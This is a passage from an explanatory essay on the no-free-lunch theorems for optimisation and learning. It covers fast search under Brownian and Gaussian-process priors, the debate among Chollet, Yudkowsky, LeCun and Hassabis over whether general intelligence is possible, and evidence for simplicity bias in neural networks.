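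For continuous functions, assumptions about how fast values change can make search very quick. *Optimistic Optimization of a Brownian* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2019) uses Brownian motion on the interval from 0 to 1 as its prior, so the function is the jagged path of a continuous random walk. The algorithm divides the interval into pieces and gives each piece an upper bound equal to the higher of its two end values plus an allowance that depends on its width. It repeatedly evaluates the function at the midpoint of the piece with the highest bound and splits the piece there. The path rarely exceeds these bounds, so the algorithm can safely neglect pieces with low bounds.

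The adaptive method needs an expected number of evaluations of order log²(1/ε) to get within ε of the maximum with probability at least 1 − ε. The best method that fixes all its points in advance needs on the order of 1/√ε. For ε = 10^(−12), ignoring constant factors, that is about 760 evaluations compared with a million. The result concerns approximate maxima, so it does not translate directly into optimisation time on a finite X.

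Smoother functions allow even faster progress. A Gaussian process is a prior under which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, usually with similar values at nearby points. *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations* (de Freitas, Smola and Zoghi, 2012) proves that, under such a prior and some regularity conditions, the shortfall from the maximum decreases almost exponentially with the number of noise-free evaluations. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) studies a standard algorithm that evaluates the point with the highest plausible value. For functions from certain known smooth classes, the sum of its shortfalls over all evaluations stays below a fixed bound, however long the search continues.

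In all these cases, the value at one point gives information about other points. One might try to get the same benefit without such specific assumptions by keeping m but making needle functions less probable. If needle functions had a total probability of 1/|X|, spread evenly among them, they would add only about half an evaluation to the average.

Needles on a flat background are only one of many hard families. Another consists of a smooth curve with a single peak, plus a higher spike at an arbitrary point. The spike can go in about |X| places, each resulting function takes only about log2|X| more bits to describe than the curve, and the values elsewhere don't reveal where the spike is. By the argument of Theorem 22, m also assigns this family a constant share of the probability. The same argument applies to spikes on any other simple background.

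Everitt and colleagues count dominance as a merit of m, but it makes linear growth in search time unavoidable, because any prior that reserves a fixed share for every computable prior must reserve one for the uniform prior on needle functions. A prior that allows faster search must therefore give up dominance. Brownian motion does so by making a high spike between two very close points extremely improbable.

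## What does the result show about general-purpose optimisers and inductive bias?

Several AI researchers have used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that general intelligence cannot exist. Their argument depends on whether one averages over problems using the uniform prior or the universal distribution m.

### The argument from no free lunch

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made this argument in a 2017 essay that disputed the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. Chollet wrote that there is no "general" intelligence because, by the theorem, "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". Intelligence would then make sense only in relation to a specific problem.

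Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted this passage and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He starts with coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, a rule that goes back to Bayes and Laplace puts the probability that the next toss lands heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Someone who thinks all sequences are equally likely would still say 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row.

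Laplace's rule cannot do better than the even-odds rule on every sequence, because the probabilities of all sequences add up to 1, and raising some means lowering others. But the gains and losses are very unequal. If 100 tosses all land heads, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability of 1/101, while the even-odds rule gives it about 8 × 10^(−31). If 50 land heads and 50 land tails, the probability under Laplace's rule is only about eight times lower than under the even-odds rule.

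Yudkowsky then ranks methods by generality. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is the least general. Laplace's rule is more general, and a person is more general still, because a person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Solomonoff induction is the most general. The ranking assumes structured, "low-entropy" environments, in which patterns tend to continue. Humans can function on the Moon, for instance, because past experience still helps predict the future there.

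The dispute returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that humans only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that in theory such an architecture can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

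Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue the other side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They take the theorem to mean that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. They infer that defining general AI to cover "literally anything computable" sets an infeasible goal, and would rather judge a system by how fast it learns new and useful tasks.

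Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite supply of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument is separate from the theorem and weaker, because it assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, whereas a single sorting routine can sort every list. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that tasks can also interfere with one another.

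### Three different claims

The participants are arguing about three claims, which the theorems treat very differently.

| Claim | Under the uniform prior | Under m |
|---|---|---|
| No optimiser is the best on every function | True | True |
| All optimisers are equally good on average | True | False if X is large enough |
| Some optimiser's expected search time grows more slowly than X | True for a fixed Y | False |

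No optimiser is the best on every function, and showing this doesn't require a prior over functions. Every optimiser has to test some point first, and if a function's optimum is somewhere else, an optimiser that starts at the optimum will beat it. This doesn't rule out general intelligence, because a method can be good at every problem anyone cares about without being the best at any of them.

Chollet needs the much stronger claim that all methods perform equally well on average on the problems an intelligent system will actually meet. Everitt and colleagues show that optimisers do not all perform equally well on average under m. This doesn't prove that m describes the real world, as Wolpert's objection to the prior makes clear. But Chollet would have to show that the real distribution of problems is block uniform, or nearly so, and he assumes this when he appeals to the theorem.

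Even someone who partly believes in the uniform prior also has reason to ignore it when choosing an optimiser. Suppose a person gives it a probability of 99 per cent and some structured prior the other 1 per cent. The uniform part adds the same amount to every optimiser's expected score, so only the structured prior affects which optimiser is best.

Goldfeder and colleagues state the theorem as the claim that nothing is best at everything, but infeasibility does not follow from that claim. They would need to show that no system can do well enough across computable problems. Wolpert and Macready's theorem cannot show this, because under the uniform prior every optimiser is quick on average when the search has few possible outcomes. The 2014 paper would have been a better citation, because it proves that every optimiser's expected search time under m grows in proportion to X. Even that is limited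 support, because the constant of proportionality may be small and much of the average may come from rare functions.

Yudkowsky's argument only requires that some methods do better than others on real-world problems, and the free lunch under m is a formal counterpart of that claim. However, the ranking of methods by generality rests on examples of prediction, so it doesn't follow that the same ranking holds for search. Even a Solomonoff inductor, which ranks highest, would have to test about half the space on average to find a needle that was equally likely to be anywhere.

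Hassabis's claim is about what a system can do given enough time, and none of the theorems contradicts it. But for search on a finite X this is a very low standard, because going through the mixtures in alphabetical order also finds the maximum of every function, with enough time to test them all. Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right to reply that limits on time and memory matter. They add that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is less persuasive because it counts every function equally, and almost all of them look like tables of coin tosses, which few people would want a system to be able to learn.

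### What a black box leaves out

All of these theorems count evaluations of a function that the optimiser cannot look inside. Suppose the function is a line of code that returns 1 if x is 7,340,033 and 0 otherwise, and X has ten million points. If the point that returns 1 could be anywhere, a black-box search takes about five million evaluations on average to find it. A programmer who reads the code needs only one evaluation.

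Reading the problem does not always help so much. If the code returns 1 only when x solves a difficult equation, the programmer might have to replace a lot of testing with a lot of computing. The theorems don't count computing time, so they set no limit on how fast the equation could be solved. They also have little bearing on the training of neural networks. This is optimisation but not black-box optimisation, because the usual method uses the network's formula to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters accordingly.

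Experience with earlier problems does not by itself avoid the no free lunch theorem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for sequences of problems. If every sequence is equally likely, every function is equally likely to come next, whatever the earlier problems were. Under that assumption, a laboratory that found the same ingredient in the best drug for each of 100 diseases would still have no reason to try that ingredient for the next disease.

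Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. They imagine creatures that each compute some function on 19 inputs and die if they give a wrong answer. If the initial population is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance when they face a new input on the fourth. So past experience, even that of a whole species, helps only if there is already some bias about how problems resemble one another.

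Their choice of bias is Solomonoff's prior with access to everything the learner already knows, so a program can be short by drawing on that knowledge. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. Plain Solomonoff induction doesn't have access to what the learner knows, so methods that use background knowledge can beat it by a wide margin.

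That theorem concerns prediction, and giving the prior more information would not stop search time from growing linearly. A program for a needle function can ignore the extra information, so needle functions would keep their constant share of the probability. Knowledge of earlier problems makes search fast on average only if it justifies treating hidden needles as rare.

### Why simplicity helps prediction more than search

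In supervised learning, an algorithm sees the values of f at some points, the training data, and predicts its values at the others. If f has two possible values and the prior is uniform, every algorithm gets half of its predictions wrong on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved that under a Solomonoff prior some algorithm does better than this when there are enough points. The paper called the result "extremely weak" because the improvement could be tiny.

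Their main theorem is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest function that fits the training data and uses it for all other predictions. If f has a complexity of K bits and the training data are a small random fraction θ of n points, the share of wrong predictions is at most about

2K / (θn).

For a 500-bit function on a million points, with a tenth of the values known, the bound is about 1 per cent, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits. The bound holds for each compressible function, not just on average. No computer can run the algorithm exactly, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest approximating it with ordinary compression software.

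The training data must be broad enough. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, f is the first bit of each of the 16 four-bit strings. If an algorithm is trained on only the first eight strings, every value of f in its data is 0. The simplest guess is that f is always 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. A random selection of strings would probably have revealed the pattern.

Lattimore and Hutter remark that optimisation is more complex because an optimiser has to select its own data. Everitt and colleagues also point to the conflict between testing points that would reveal a lot about f and testing the point most likely to be the maximum. Needle functions are hard for an optimiser because it scores badly if it misses the needle, whereas a predictor can miss it and still score well. The conflict that Everitt and colleagues describe cannot be the cause, because exploring a needle function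 reveals almost nothing about it.

Search therefore needs functions whose values give some indication of where the maximum is, as they can when nearby points have similar values. Suppose the laboratory can arrange its mixtures in a line so that the outcome changes by at most 1 from each mixture to the next. If the best outcome so far is 90 and a new test gives 40, no mixture within 50 steps of the new one can exceed 90, so that single test rules out 101 mixtures. Functions with such a limit on their steepness are called Lipschitz functions, and Everitt and colleagues cite work on free lunches for them.

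The limit has to be small compared with the function's range of values. A needle function also changes by at most 1 at each step, but its only values are 0 and 1, so finding a 0 at one point rules out only that point as the location of the 1.

A simple function need not have similar values at neighbouring points. If a short rule scrambles the values of a smooth function across X, the new function is more complex by at most about the length of the rule, but neighbouring points may now have quite different values, and hill climbing no longer works. An optimiser that knew the rule could undo the scrambling. An optimiser needs to know which points resemble one another, and the length of the shortest program for f does not provide that information.

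### Simplicity bias in neural networks

When Chollet wrote the essay, most AI systems did one narrow task, such as playing Go. Since then a single type of neural network, the transformer, has replaced specialised systems in one field after another. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this happened because neural networks favour functions of low complexity, which suits them to real data, since real data have low Kolmogorov complexity.

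To test the claim about data, they used trained networks to compress the labels of several datasets. A compressed network and the corrections to its predictions usually took up far less space in total than the list of labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels were random. They also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column. A small network of a type designed for photographs learned to classify these images well, although the tables had no spatial structure. An error bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed came close to its actual error.

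As evidence for the claim about networks, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so they also used untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters to generate 100,000 binary sequences of length 100. These were simpler on average than sequences of coin tosses.

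Such results show that simplicity and good predictions go together, but some other property of the networks could be responsible for the predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed this by varying the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions that give a 0 or a 1 for each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They set the parameters of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. With a narrow spread of parameters, the probability of a function was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), which has the same form as m. Here K is an estimate of the function's complexity from a compression algorithm.

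The exponent matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The two factors cancel, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. With a much wider spread of parameters, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this did not make up for the far greater number of complex functions.

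Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the version with the weaker bias made many more errors. On very complex targets both did badly, and a learner that picked at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. Wider parameter spreads also gave worse results on two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is the best evidence so far that the bias itself matters, although changing the spread may also change other things about a network. Mingard and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than normal, and they do not claim that it explains why some good networks outperform others.

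*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) suggests that ordinary training methods add to the bias. It argues that the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small already acts as a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

Others doubt how much these findings explain. Sterkenburg points out that any predictor that can be run must use a computable measure of description length, so it does not share whatever objectivity Kolmogorov complexity has. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that classical learning theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good predictions, but that there is no such proof for choosing a simple individual model. It also reports an argument that the bias of a common type of network is nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for tables of data, which fits poorly with Goldblum and colleagues'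 success on tables. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the role of simplicity bias differs even between kinds of image task.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models. They are right that the theorems do not show that experts must choose a method by hand for each problem. They calculate that if one tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picks the best, there is a 99 per cent probability that its error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The estimate of its error is therefore very likely to be accurate, but the calculation does not guarantee that any of the models is good.

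But the theorems still help us judge explanations of why learning works. Such an explanation must state the conditions under which learning works, since no method works under all conditions. This requirement is known as the No Free Lunch Razor. For example, people sometimes explain the success of neural networks by their ability to approximate any continuous function. That fails the test because it doesn't explain why a network should pick a function that predicts well from among the many that fit the data. Goldblum and colleagues' own explanation passes because it requires the data to be compressible.

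Search would need a different condition. All these experiments measure how well a network predicts values at new points, and a network could do that almost perfectly on a needle function without finding the needle. To learn whether general-purpose optimisers can be fast in practice, researchers would have to measure how much the values of real objective functions help guide a search towards the maximum.
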